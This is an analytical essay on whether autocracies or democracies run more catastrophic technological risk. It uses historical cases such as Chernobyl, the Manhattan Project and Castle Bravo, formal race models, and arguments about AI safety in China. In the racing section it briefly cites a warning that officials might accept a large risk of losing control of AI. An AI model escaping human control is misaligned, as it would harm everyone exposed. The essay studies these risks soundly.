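# Autocracies, democracies and catastrophic technological risk: the historical record and its bearing on AI

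## What the question asks and how regimes are classified

The question is whether states that concentrate power have run more catastrophic risks with technology than states that divide it. An autocracy, or concentrated regime, is a state whose rulers cannot lose office through a competitive election and face few independent checks. A democracy, or pluralistic regime, has competitive elections and a free press, courts and a legislature that can each oppose the executive. The question now has practical importance because people disagree about whether very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be safer in the hands of a few or of many.

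A catastrophic technological risk is a chance that a technology, or a policy for using it, will kill very many people or do lasting damage on a national or global scale. This definition includes risks that never led to harm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the American and Soviet governments risked a nuclear war that did not happen. A list of disasters would omit the crisis but include the deadly 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, even though the crisis put far more lives at risk.

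Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given person dies, while societal risk concerns the probability of a single event that kills many people. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people. If a plant has a million neighbours and a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all of them, each neighbour's risk is a hundred times below Starr's bound, but a single accident could still kill a million people. Catastrophic risk is societal risk, so a state can run a lot of it while keeping the risk to each citizen low.

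The question is hard mainly because a government can take serious risks for years without causing harm. Suppose a government runs a 1% chance of disaster every year for twenty years. It has about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster throughout (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), and a historian who counts disasters will probably judge it cautious. The worst catastrophes are also rare, so there are few to count, and the most secretive states have left the poorest records. Even routine statistics may be unreliable. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) cites evidence that autocracies over-report their economic output, and a government surely has more reason to hide a leak from a weapons laboratory than a bad year of growth.

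### Scales of democracy

Two scales are the main tools for placing states between autocracy and democracy. One comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to rate hundreds of features of political life as far back as 1789. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the index combines an electoral component (clean elections, freedom of expression and association) with a liberal component (civil liberties, the rule of law, and legislative and judicial checks on the executive). The liberal component is more relevant to the question about risk, because a ruler who won a fair election may still be able to start a dangerous programme unopposed.

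A simpler scheme uses the same data to sort countries into four types. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose their chief executive in multi-party elections. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines an electoral autocracy as a regime that holds multi-party elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them meaningful, and an electoral democracy as one whose elections are free and fair. A liberal democracy also has working checks on the executive. Nord and colleagues counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. They also warn that 21 countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on either side.

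The older scale is Polity, produced by the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation in Virginia. It runs from −10 to +10, and a state scoring +6 or above counts as a democracy. Its coders assess how a state recruits its executive, how far other bodies constrain that executive, and how open political competition is. The public data stop at 2018, and the project lost its American government funding in 2020.

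These scales can disagree sharply, and the United States is currently the clearest example. Nord and colleagues no longer count it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. Their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third during 2025, but their electoral measures held steady, so they still count it as an electoral democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace scored it +8 for 2021 but 0 from January 2025, and no longer considers it a democracy. Much of the difference probably comes from weighting. Polity's coders gave the American executive the score that denotes unlimited authority, whereas V-Dem uses elections to separate democracies from autocracies. The Center announced its new score in a website notice, not in its released data, so the score perhaps deserves less weight.

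Nord and colleagues put American democracy in 2025 back at its 1965 level. If that is right, the United States was probably not a liberal democracy by this measure when it built the atomic bomb or confronted the Soviet Union over Cuba either, and calling it simply a "democracy" leaves out a good deal. Knutsen thinks of democracy and autocracy as a continuum and divides it in two for convenience, so "autocratic" is shorthand for a relatively low degree of democracy.

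### Types of autocracy, and the Soviet example

A low score on either scale does not show who, if anyone, can stop the ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, sorted 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. In a party-based regime, a ruling party controls these, and its institutions can at times constrain or replace the leader. In a military regime, the ruler is an officer constrained by other officers. In a personalist regime, one man, whether military or civilian, decides policy and appointments at his own discretion, and no party or army can restrain him. Monarchies and a few rarer types have their own categories, and some regimes are hybrids. Distinguishing a military regime from a personalist one led by an officer takes some care, so coders answered factual questions, such as whether the dictator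 had jailed or killed fellow officers.

This typology does not line up neatly with the democracy scales. Geddes and colleagues found that party-based regimes usually have somewhat lower Polity scores than personalist ones. A ruler whom a party can remove may therefore be rated more autocratic than a ruler nobody can remove, so using Polity scores to measure concentration of power would put some autocracies in the wrong order. The distinction matters for dangerous decisions. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships hold leaders accountable for starting international conflicts, but that personalist regimes have no domestic audience that can do so effectively.

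The Soviet Union moved a long way along this dimension while the same party ruled. By the late 1930s nobody could restrain Joseph Stalin. His successors had to be more careful. Opponents within the leadership forced a showdown with Nikita Khrushchev in 1957 and, according to *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship*, very nearly won. The party's Central Committee removed him in October 1964, according to ICPP's *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1980), part of a comparative survey of political parties. Leonid Brezhnev then shared the leadership with Aleksei Kosygin and did not stand visibly above his colleagues until about 1970. Stalin's rule was personalist, and Brezhnev's, at least in its first years, was party-based. Voters had no real choice under either man, so a measure based on elections would barely register the change.

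Measures of personal power can miss it as well. Marquez, in *An index of personal power*, goes through several of them. One divides the number of leadership changes over a regime's whole life by its length in years. That produces a single average for the entire Soviet period, and Lenin, Stalin and Brezhnev come out equal. Another, by Magaloni, Chu and Min, takes the share of the regime's life that each leader has held office, squares it, and adds up the results:

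personalism = Σ (years in office of leader *i* ÷ age of the regime)²

A regime that has had only one leader scores 1, and a regime that changes leader every year scores 1/*n* after *n* years. The problem is that founders always score 1, however weak they are. If Lenin's rule is counted as six years and Stalin's as beginning in 1924, Lenin scores 1 throughout, but Stalin scores 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 in 1937, at the height of the Terror. Expert judgement does a little better. ICPP's *Party 671* (1980) gives the Soviet party 5 for leadership concentration in the first half of the period it covers, because Stalin dominated until his death in March 1953, and 4 in the second half. The score falls, as it should, but only slightly for so large a change.

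So "concentrated" is a matter of degree, and the degree can change from leader to leader within one regime. It also varies among democracies. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021), which covers 1991 to 2020, reports a recent rise in personalism among them.

### Concentrated pockets inside democracies

A democracy can also contain concentrated pockets, which are bodies whose few leaders can take a catastrophic risk without the consent, and sometimes without the knowledge, of the institutions that normally check power. Secret weapons programmes are the standard example. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent enormous sums of public money while only a handful of members of Congress knew about it. A commercial example is a firm whose founder holds most of the voting shares, because the other shareholders cannot outvote the founder.

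National scales are not designed to detect such pockets. Polity covers only the institutions of central government and the political groups acting within its authority, according to *The Polity Project*, a University of Central Florida guide. So a country can score +10 even if one person decides whether a private laboratory goes ahead with an experiment. V-Dem's index comes closer because it includes legislative oversight, but it still gives one score for the whole country.

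Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have become a pocket of this kind because they now decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. Their argument draws on Starr, who held that in a democracy the technical expert's role ends with quantifying a risk, and society's decision-makers settle how much of it the public should bear. He saw experts making that decision as a mark of an autocratic society. He also grouped military organisations with autocratic powers because both weigh risk by its effect on the whole and neglect the individual.

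This is a fairly persuasive account of who sets the thresholds, but it goes too far if it means that such a firm is a small autocracy. When a company operates in a democracy, courts can demand its documents, legislators can change the law, and employees can resign and talk to a newspaper. A Soviet weapons institute faced no such outside checks. It is unclear whether these checks work quickly enough to matter, since a single bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

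### Four stages of comparison

Regime type alone is too coarse to explain a disaster or near miss, because the same state can handle one part of an episode well and another badly. It helps to divide each case into four stages.

Choice is the decision to take the risk, including who made it and whose consent they needed. A veto point is a person or body whose consent is necessary. Warning is noticing the danger, and the question is whether the engineers or officials who saw it could safely tell someone with the power to act. Disclosure is telling the people exposed. The disclosure lag is the time between an authority learning of an accident and telling the public or those affected, and historians can sometimes establish it to the hour. Correction is stopping the policy or repairing the damage, and the time it takes is measured separately, from when good evidence of the error exists.

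This division into stages makes it easier to study risks that did not end in disaster, because somebody still chose the risk and somebody may have warned against it. It also allows for concentrated power either increasing or reducing risk. A leader who can start a programme alone can often end it alone, and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a president's decision. The stages still affect one another, since a choice made in secret leaves fewer people able to warn against it.

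The main historical cases follow in date order, each with its regime at the time. China's label is debatable because a Communist party ruled there as well. *Jessica Weeks*, a UW–Madison profile of the political scientist, names Mao Zedong alongside Saddam Hussein as the stereotypical dictator of a regime with an unchecked leader.

| Date | Country | Regime type | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s–1964 | Soviet Union | Personalist under Stalin, then party-based | Lysenko's crop biology |
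| 1942–1945 | United States | Democracy, with a secret programme | First atomic bombs |
| 1943–1949 | Soviet Union | Personalist | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| 1957 | Soviet Union | Party-based | Nuclear waste tank at Mayak |
| 1957 | United Kingdom | Democracy | Windscale reactor |
| 1958–1962 | China | Personalist | Farming methods of the Great Leap Forward |
| 1962 | United States and Soviet Union | Democracy; party-based | Nuclear missiles in Cuba |
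| 1969 | United States | Democracy | Biological weapons (renunciation) |
| 1970s–early 1990s | Soviet Union | Party-based | Biological weapons (secret programme) |
| 1979 | United States | Democracy | Three Mile Island reactor |
| 1986 | Soviet Union | Party-based | Chernobyl reactor |
| 2011 | Japan | Democracy | Fukushima reactors |

Except for Mao's China, every autocratic case in the table is from the Soviet Union, so a habit peculiar to the Soviet Union could easily be mistaken for an effect of autocracy.

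## The case that concentrated power takes more catastrophic risks

People who hold this view claim that an autocrat learns of dangers late and that nobody can stop him when he is wrong. They do not usually claim that autocrats enjoy danger more than other politicians do. The view allows for cautious dictators and reckless presidents, so long as a reckless dictator does more damage than a reckless president before anyone checks him.

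### Caplan on totalitarian states

The economist Bryan Caplan applied the argument to global catastrophes in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He focuses on totalitarian governments, a subset of autocracies that, as he uses the term, try to remake human behaviour and not merely stay in power. He takes their usual features from the historian Richard Pipes: an ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the army, and central command of the economy. His main examples are the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China. He classes China after Mao as authoritarian, which he treats as a milder and more durable type, so his argument does not automatically apply to the present Chinese government.

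Caplan observes that totalitarian leaders failed to foresee events that they themselves regarded as catastrophic. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade the Soviet Union, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan attributes this partly to the concentration of power, which let one man's peculiarities decide the fate of millions. Fear made such failures worse, because warning of a disaster was close to dissent and therefore to disloyalty, so people kept quiet. The ruling party may accept extra disasters in exchange for control. For everyone else, those disasters are an indirect harm of totalitarian rule, in addition to the more than 100 million civilians whom, by Caplan's count, these governments killed.

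However, he thinks totalitarian methods work very well for goals that a state can reach by brute force or by mobilising resources. His example is how quickly Stalin got nuclear weapons once he had made them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. He concludes that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but are "in some ways better-equipped ...".

Readers have disagreed about how much this concession matters. A commenter on *Book review* (2008), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, called it useless knowledge, and dangerous if it weakened efforts against totalitarian regimes, because very few natural disasters kill as many people as Stalin's famines did. A reply said it might matter if a large asteroid were due to hit the Earth in five years, but warned that would-be totalitarians have a motive to exaggerate such threats. The concession is probably smaller than it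 seems, because it applies only once a regime takes a danger seriously, and Caplan expects these regimes to fail at that step. His example is also awkward, because Stalin was efficient at producing a new source of catastrophic risk.

Most of the chapter concerns a different danger, a totalitarian government that covers the whole world and never falls. Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because new leaders lost faith in them, largely after seeing how much better people lived elsewhere. The leaders of a world government would have no other countries to compare with. He also values having many governments because people can compare their policies and work out which are best, so a single government would lose one of the main ways of discovering its mistakes. He gives a 5% probability to a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts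 a thousand years or more. The figure rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall at all. He admits these are guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he thinks the risk depends on keeping states separate.

Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because he thought modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly long enough to do so. He worried more that exaggerated fear of some other catastrophe would become the excuse for a world government, which could itself become totalitarian. He thought an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

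### From Chernobyl to AI accidents in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, make this case about AI in their Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023). They note that people in the Cold War mostly feared the arms race, but the era's worst nuclear catastrophe, Chernobyl, came from a badly designed power station, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government's handling of the crisis. They expect something similar with AI, where the world is watching for autonomous weapons but the disaster may be an accident. They consider the danger most severe in China.

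In a survey that Ipsos published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attribute the difference to what they call disaster amnesia. They argue that the Chinese government suppresses news of accidents, so the public does not learn to fear new technology and cannot press for safer practice. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, for instance, the government announced reforms and buried the wreckage. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says she is worried by the causes of this optimism, including a loose safety culture in which technological promise nearly always outweighs risk. She does not think optimism alone would make China dangerous.

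Drexel and Kelley also worry about haste. China's government wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and they compare this with earlier drives such as the Great Leap Forward, in which an estimated 30 million people starved. A smaller example is the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, during which a rocket hit a Chinese town. They add that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the country in front. This may well be true, but it would also apply to a democracy that was trying to catch up.

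Their remaining evidence is about how Chinese officials handle emergencies. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. There were many early reports, but local officials suppressed them for years to protect their careers, and many of those officials were later promoted. The government then covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months.

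Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers reached the same conclusion in a longer CNAS report, *Catalyzing Crisis* (Drexel and Withers, 2024). They call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risks they survey. They define a catastrophe as an event that needs the highest level of state response and whose effects the state at first cannot manage, or mismanages. If the same accident happened in two countries and only one government mismanaged it, the accident may count as a catastrophe in that country and only a disaster in the other. A country that handles crises badly will therefore have more AI catastrophes partly by definition, even if its laboratories have no more accidents than anyone else's.

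The notes to the report's introduction cover ChatGPT's growth, an American commission's view of AI, two companies' safety plans, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and American public opinion, none of which supports the claim about China. The body of the report makes the case about China, using much the same material as the essay: the Ipsos survey, the Great Leap Forward, the satellite launches and the handling of Covid-19. This is reasonable evidence about public attitudes and past crises, but weak evidence about the rate of AI accidents, which nobody can estimate from a list of things that went wrong in one country. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that China's AI drive had not yet produced any crisis when they wrote, and that the United States also runs a high risk of damaging failures.

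One of their cases does not fit very well. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, worked in secret and on his own initiative, and the government turned against him after an international outcry. His case is better evidence of weak oversight than of a ruler with too much power, and a government with stricter control of its laboratories might have stopped him. The HIV scandal fits much better, because officials kept quiet to protect their careers.

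Drexel and Kelley expect the objection that China regulates AI more readily than the United States. They answer that much of this regulation serves to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. That answer looks less complete now that a Chinese framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), pairs specific AI risks with technical countermeasures. Drexel and Kelley also expect the objection that China's AI systems are less advanced, and they answer that engineers can steal or copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features.

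### Five ways concentration could raise the risk

The strength of the historical analogies depends on the mechanisms behind them. If the mechanisms are real, they should operate in a reactor, a weapons laboratory or an AI company, and it should be possible to say when they would fail.

The best-known argument is that subordinates withhold bad news. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a closely related problem, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler's subjects fear him, the less he can tell who really supports him, because frightened people and loyal people behave alike. Repression therefore makes people more obedient but leaves him less informed. Wintrobe was writing about political support, and he thought dictators partly solve the problem by buying loyalty with jobs and privileges, but the argument extends naturally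 to technical hazards. An engineer who reports a fault is punished immediately, while one who conceals it is punished only if the fault causes an accident before he has moved to another post. Kelley says that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and little chance of reaching the public, so they risk a great deal for very little effect.

A concentrated regime may also lack veto points. Suppose that any one reviewing body has a 60% chance of approving a dangerous project. If three bodies must agree and they judge independently, the chance that the project goes ahead falls to about 22% (0.6³). Vetoes also stop good projects, but less often if the reviewers can tell good projects from dangerous ones. A project that each body has a 90% chance of approving still gets through all three 73% of the time. The benefit comes entirely from the reviewers' independence, so three committees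 that take orders from one leader provide no more protection than one.

Autocrats may also be less likely to lose power for their mistakes. Caplan notes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A ruler who can stay in power through a famine has less reason to prevent one. The economist Amartya Sen's thesis that famines do not occur in functioning democracies rests on the same logic. This effect should be strongest when the danger falls on people far from the ruler, such as peasants or the neighbours of a waste site, and weaker for nuclear war, which could kill the ruler too. Elections also do little to deter leaders from risking rare disasters, because a president who runs a small annual risk will usually leave office before a disaster happens.

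Secrecy does separate harm, even when the ruler is well informed. If only the people at the top know why a reactor failed, the operators of similar reactors cannot learn from the failure. Outside scientists cannot check the official explanation either, so a wrong one may last for years. The disaster amnesia that Drexel and Kelley describe is a similar failure to learn among the public. If secrecy has these effects, people running secret programmes in democracies should also learn badly from their failures.

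Finally, an insecure ruler may gamble to keep power. Suppose a dictator has a 20% chance of staying in power if he does nothing. A crash programme would raise this to 50% but carry a 10% chance of killing a million people. If losing power probably means prison or death, the disaster adds little to what he personally stands to lose, and he has good reason to start the programme. An elected leader who is about to lose office faces a similar temptation, but losing usually means retirement rather than prison or death.

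This argument is in tension with the one about famine, which requires a ruler so secure that his victims cannot threaten him, while this one requires a ruler who fears losing power. Both can hold if he is safe from the public but not from his generals, which is fairly common for dictators. But if researchers can attribute any policy, cautious or reckless, to either the ruler's security or his insecurity, their explanation cannot be tested. They have to establish what threatened the ruler before the decision, rather than infer the threat from the decision itself.

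### A worked example of a warning

A simple calculation shows how much the first mechanism might matter. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any country.

An engineer notices a fault, and the warning has to pass through four levels of management to reach someone who can act. At each level there is a 0.7 probability that the manager passes it on. The probability that it reaches the top is

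0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

So a system in which every manager is fairly honest still loses about three warnings in four. If an independent press also discovers 30% of such faults by itself, the authorities remain ignorant only when both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.76 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53. The chance that they learn of a fault therefore rises from 24% to about 47%.

The 47% figure holds only if the press is equally likely to find a fault whether or not managers have buried it. If *c* is the probability that the press finds a buried fault, the total probability of detection is 0.24 + 0.76*c*. Journalists who depend on official sources will mostly report what the leadership already knows. If they catch only 10% of buried faults, detection is about 32%, and if they catch none, it stays at 24%. But the press can also be more likely to find a fault that managers have buried, because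 an engineer whose managers ignore him has a reason to call a newspaper. If the press catches half of the buried faults, detection rises to 62%.

The four managers may not be independent of one another either. Suppose 30% of faults would embarrass the leader, and every manager buries warnings about those and passes on the rest. Each manager still passes on 70% of warnings, but now 70% reach the top instead of 24%. Yet the leader never hears about the faults that embarrass him, and if a censor bans the same subjects, he won't learn of them from the press. This is perhaps closer to how a frightened bureaucracy works, and it means that a regime could be well informed about most hazards but unaware of the few that its own policies have created.

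An autocrat could raise the chance of a warning getting through by at least as much as a free press would, without allowing one. Removing two of the four levels raises it to 49%, compared with 47% from adding a free press. Making managers more honest, so that each passes on a warning with probability 0.9, raises it to 66%. A secret inspectorate that independently finds 30% of faults would have the same effect as the press.

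### Why autocrats also want honest information

One objection is that a dictator does not want his reactors to explode or his officials to lie to him, so he has good reason to seek honest information and sometimes to let others see it.

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin make this argument about the media in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, a dictator needs competent officials, but he cannot reward good work if the officials are his only source on how well they have done. A freer press gives him that information, but it also gives it to the public, who may overthrow him. A ruler with large oil revenues depends less on competent administration and has more to lose if he is overthrown, so he censors more. As they expected, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that oil-rich countries have less media freedom and that the effect is stronger in non-democracies.

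James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland offer a different motive in *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* (2019). They had previously found that publishing economic data makes mass protest against an autocracy more likely, but they argue that a ruler may still publish it if he fears his own elite more than the public. When the public is well informed and might rise up, a general or minister who tries to unseat the ruler risks bringing down the whole regime, himself included. This makes the elite more cautious and the ruler safer from them.

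Both arguments count against the claim that autocracies are uniformly ignorant. They also suggest that the problem should be worst under rulers with plenty of oil, who have less need of honest reporting, and under personalist rulers, who have less need to discipline their elites by disclosure. Neither implies that autocrats will be as open as democratic governments, and Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland themselves find that democracies generally release more data.

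It is much less clear that the argument extends to catastrophic hazards. Growth figures and stories about corrupt mayors are useful to a ruler partly because they expose other people's failures, whereas a leak from a secret weapons laboratory exposes his own. A dictator can allow the first kind of reporting and ban the second. He can also use private inspectors to find out about dangers, which would give him better warning without informing the people who live nearby.

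An autocrat also won't build a system to collect the information unless he wants it, so Caplan's condition that the regime must take the danger seriously applies here too. Even then the system may fail. According to Drexel and Kelley, China's government spent $850 million after SARS on public health measures to prevent another cover-up. Yet it did not acknowledge that Covid-19 could spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019.

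## The case that rivalry matters more, or that concentrated power restrains

Some people who reject this argument think regime type is the wrong focus. They hold that rivalry drives states to take catastrophic risks, or that small groups working in secret take such risks in democracies too. Others think the danger is too little central power, because nobody can now stop every reckless government or murderous individual from using a dangerous technology.

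### Rivalry between states

A government developing a new weapon can put its effort into making the weapon safe or into finishing it sooner. The more it fears that a rival will finish first, the more safety it will give up. This reasoning applies to democracies as much as to autocracies, so it could explain why both built nuclear arsenals.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model in which two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The winner uses the technology, which goes well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. At η = 0.9, a safe win by its rival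 is nearly as bad for a state as a disaster. Safety slows a state down, because its performance in the race is its research capability minus *s*.

The result is simplest when each state knows the other's capability and even a tiny advantage decides the race. If the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ, the leader wins and chooses

*s* = Δ ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1.

The risk changes with the size of the lead and the level of enmity, while the type of government stays the same. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, the risk rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.45 but enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 10%.

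The race is safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more confident that a bomb was achievable, and the American programme became much larger and less cautious.

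*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, has as a central result that a state that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. In their model, a state can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for advantage. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, presumably because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

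Under the payoffs above, rivalry can tempt a state to take a very large risk. Suppose that if the state waits, its rival is certain to win and will do so safely. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, deploying is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 90%, but at an enmity of 0.3, that chance must be below about 4%.

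Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can backfire. If states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may lead them to use it. Total risk may then fall less than expected, or even rise.

There is much less evidence about how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned the player more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised players' own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

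Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But in an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.

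This fits the rivalry view only loosely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a nuclear war or an escaped pathogen would hurt both sides.

A shared danger may restrain rivals if it is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both firms face the same risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what is safe. The firms race forever if this risk is low, but racing forever is no longer an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its capabilities for a while, because neither can tell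 whether the other is keeping to a safe pace.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The disagreement is largely about enmity. Leaders who think defeat is as bad as annihilation have little reason to slow down, however dangerous the technology is.

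### What rivalry leaves unexplained

Regime type may still matter inside a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model by assuming that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, and they cite evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the extended model, races become more dangerous as the share of autocracies grows, and a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. If this is right, democracies took some of their Cold War risks partly because the Soviet Union was an autocracy. But the model assumes that regimes differ in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do.

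The missile race of the 1950s shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Rivalry drove the build-up, but the Americans overestimated Soviet forces so badly partly because the Soviet Union was so secretive. The build-up also continued after they discovered the mistake, which fear of being behind does not explain.

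The Manhattan Project raises a similar problem. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for starting it, yet many of its scientists carried on after Germany's defeat. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks once Germany was clearly going to lose. A programme can apparently continue after the rivalry that justified it has ended, perhaps because the people running it have acquired their own reasons to continue.

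Rivals can also cooperate on safety. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without a higher authority to enforce it. Governments therefore have some choice about how to respond when rivalry pushes them to take risks.

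Rivalry explains some stages of an episode much better than others. It gives a government a reason to start a weapons programme and hide it from an enemy, but much less reason to hide a leak at a civilian power station from people living nearby, or to keep using a planting method that does not work.

### Elites and secret institutions in democracies

Another view is that the important division is between the people who choose a risk and the people exposed to it, and that democracies have this division too.

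The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in 1954, is a clear case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The scientists planned the test in secret and calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes would contribute to the explosion. The other contributed too, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The islanders had no vote in American elections, so even a perfectly informed American electorate would have been choosing the risk for other people.

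In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, make a related criticism of their own field. They argue that its dominant approach serves the interests of elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk, which the field usually defines as a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be chosen in a random draw from the population. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, its funders include billionaires, and its ideas have reached the British government and the United Nations.

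Cremer and Kemp worry mainly about values. They say the field's original framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach, combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Under Bostrom's early definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. If a small group with such views decides which risks are worth taking, it may accept dangers that almost everyone else would refuse.

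Cremer and Kemp give AI as an example. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet his recommendations favour research into safe artificial general intelligence over delaying, stopping or democratically controlling the technology. They suspect he either assumes the technology is coming anyway or wants it for what it could achieve. They would prefer wider deliberation about such choices, and mention citizen surveys, moratoria and transparency measures as alternatives.

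This is a good argument about who should decide, but weaker evidence about who has caused the danger. Cremer and Kemp examine a research field and its recommendations rather than comparing the accident records of elite-run and publicly controlled programmes. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. A better-informed public would not necessarily have been more cautious either. Many Americans might well have supported a secret bomb project in 1942 if asked.

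It is also unclear how far the argument counts against the concentration view, because secret programmes in democracies themselves concentrate power. If newspapers and courts eventually expose such programmes, democracies and autocracies could start equally dangerous ones but differ a good deal in how soon they admit and correct their mistakes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

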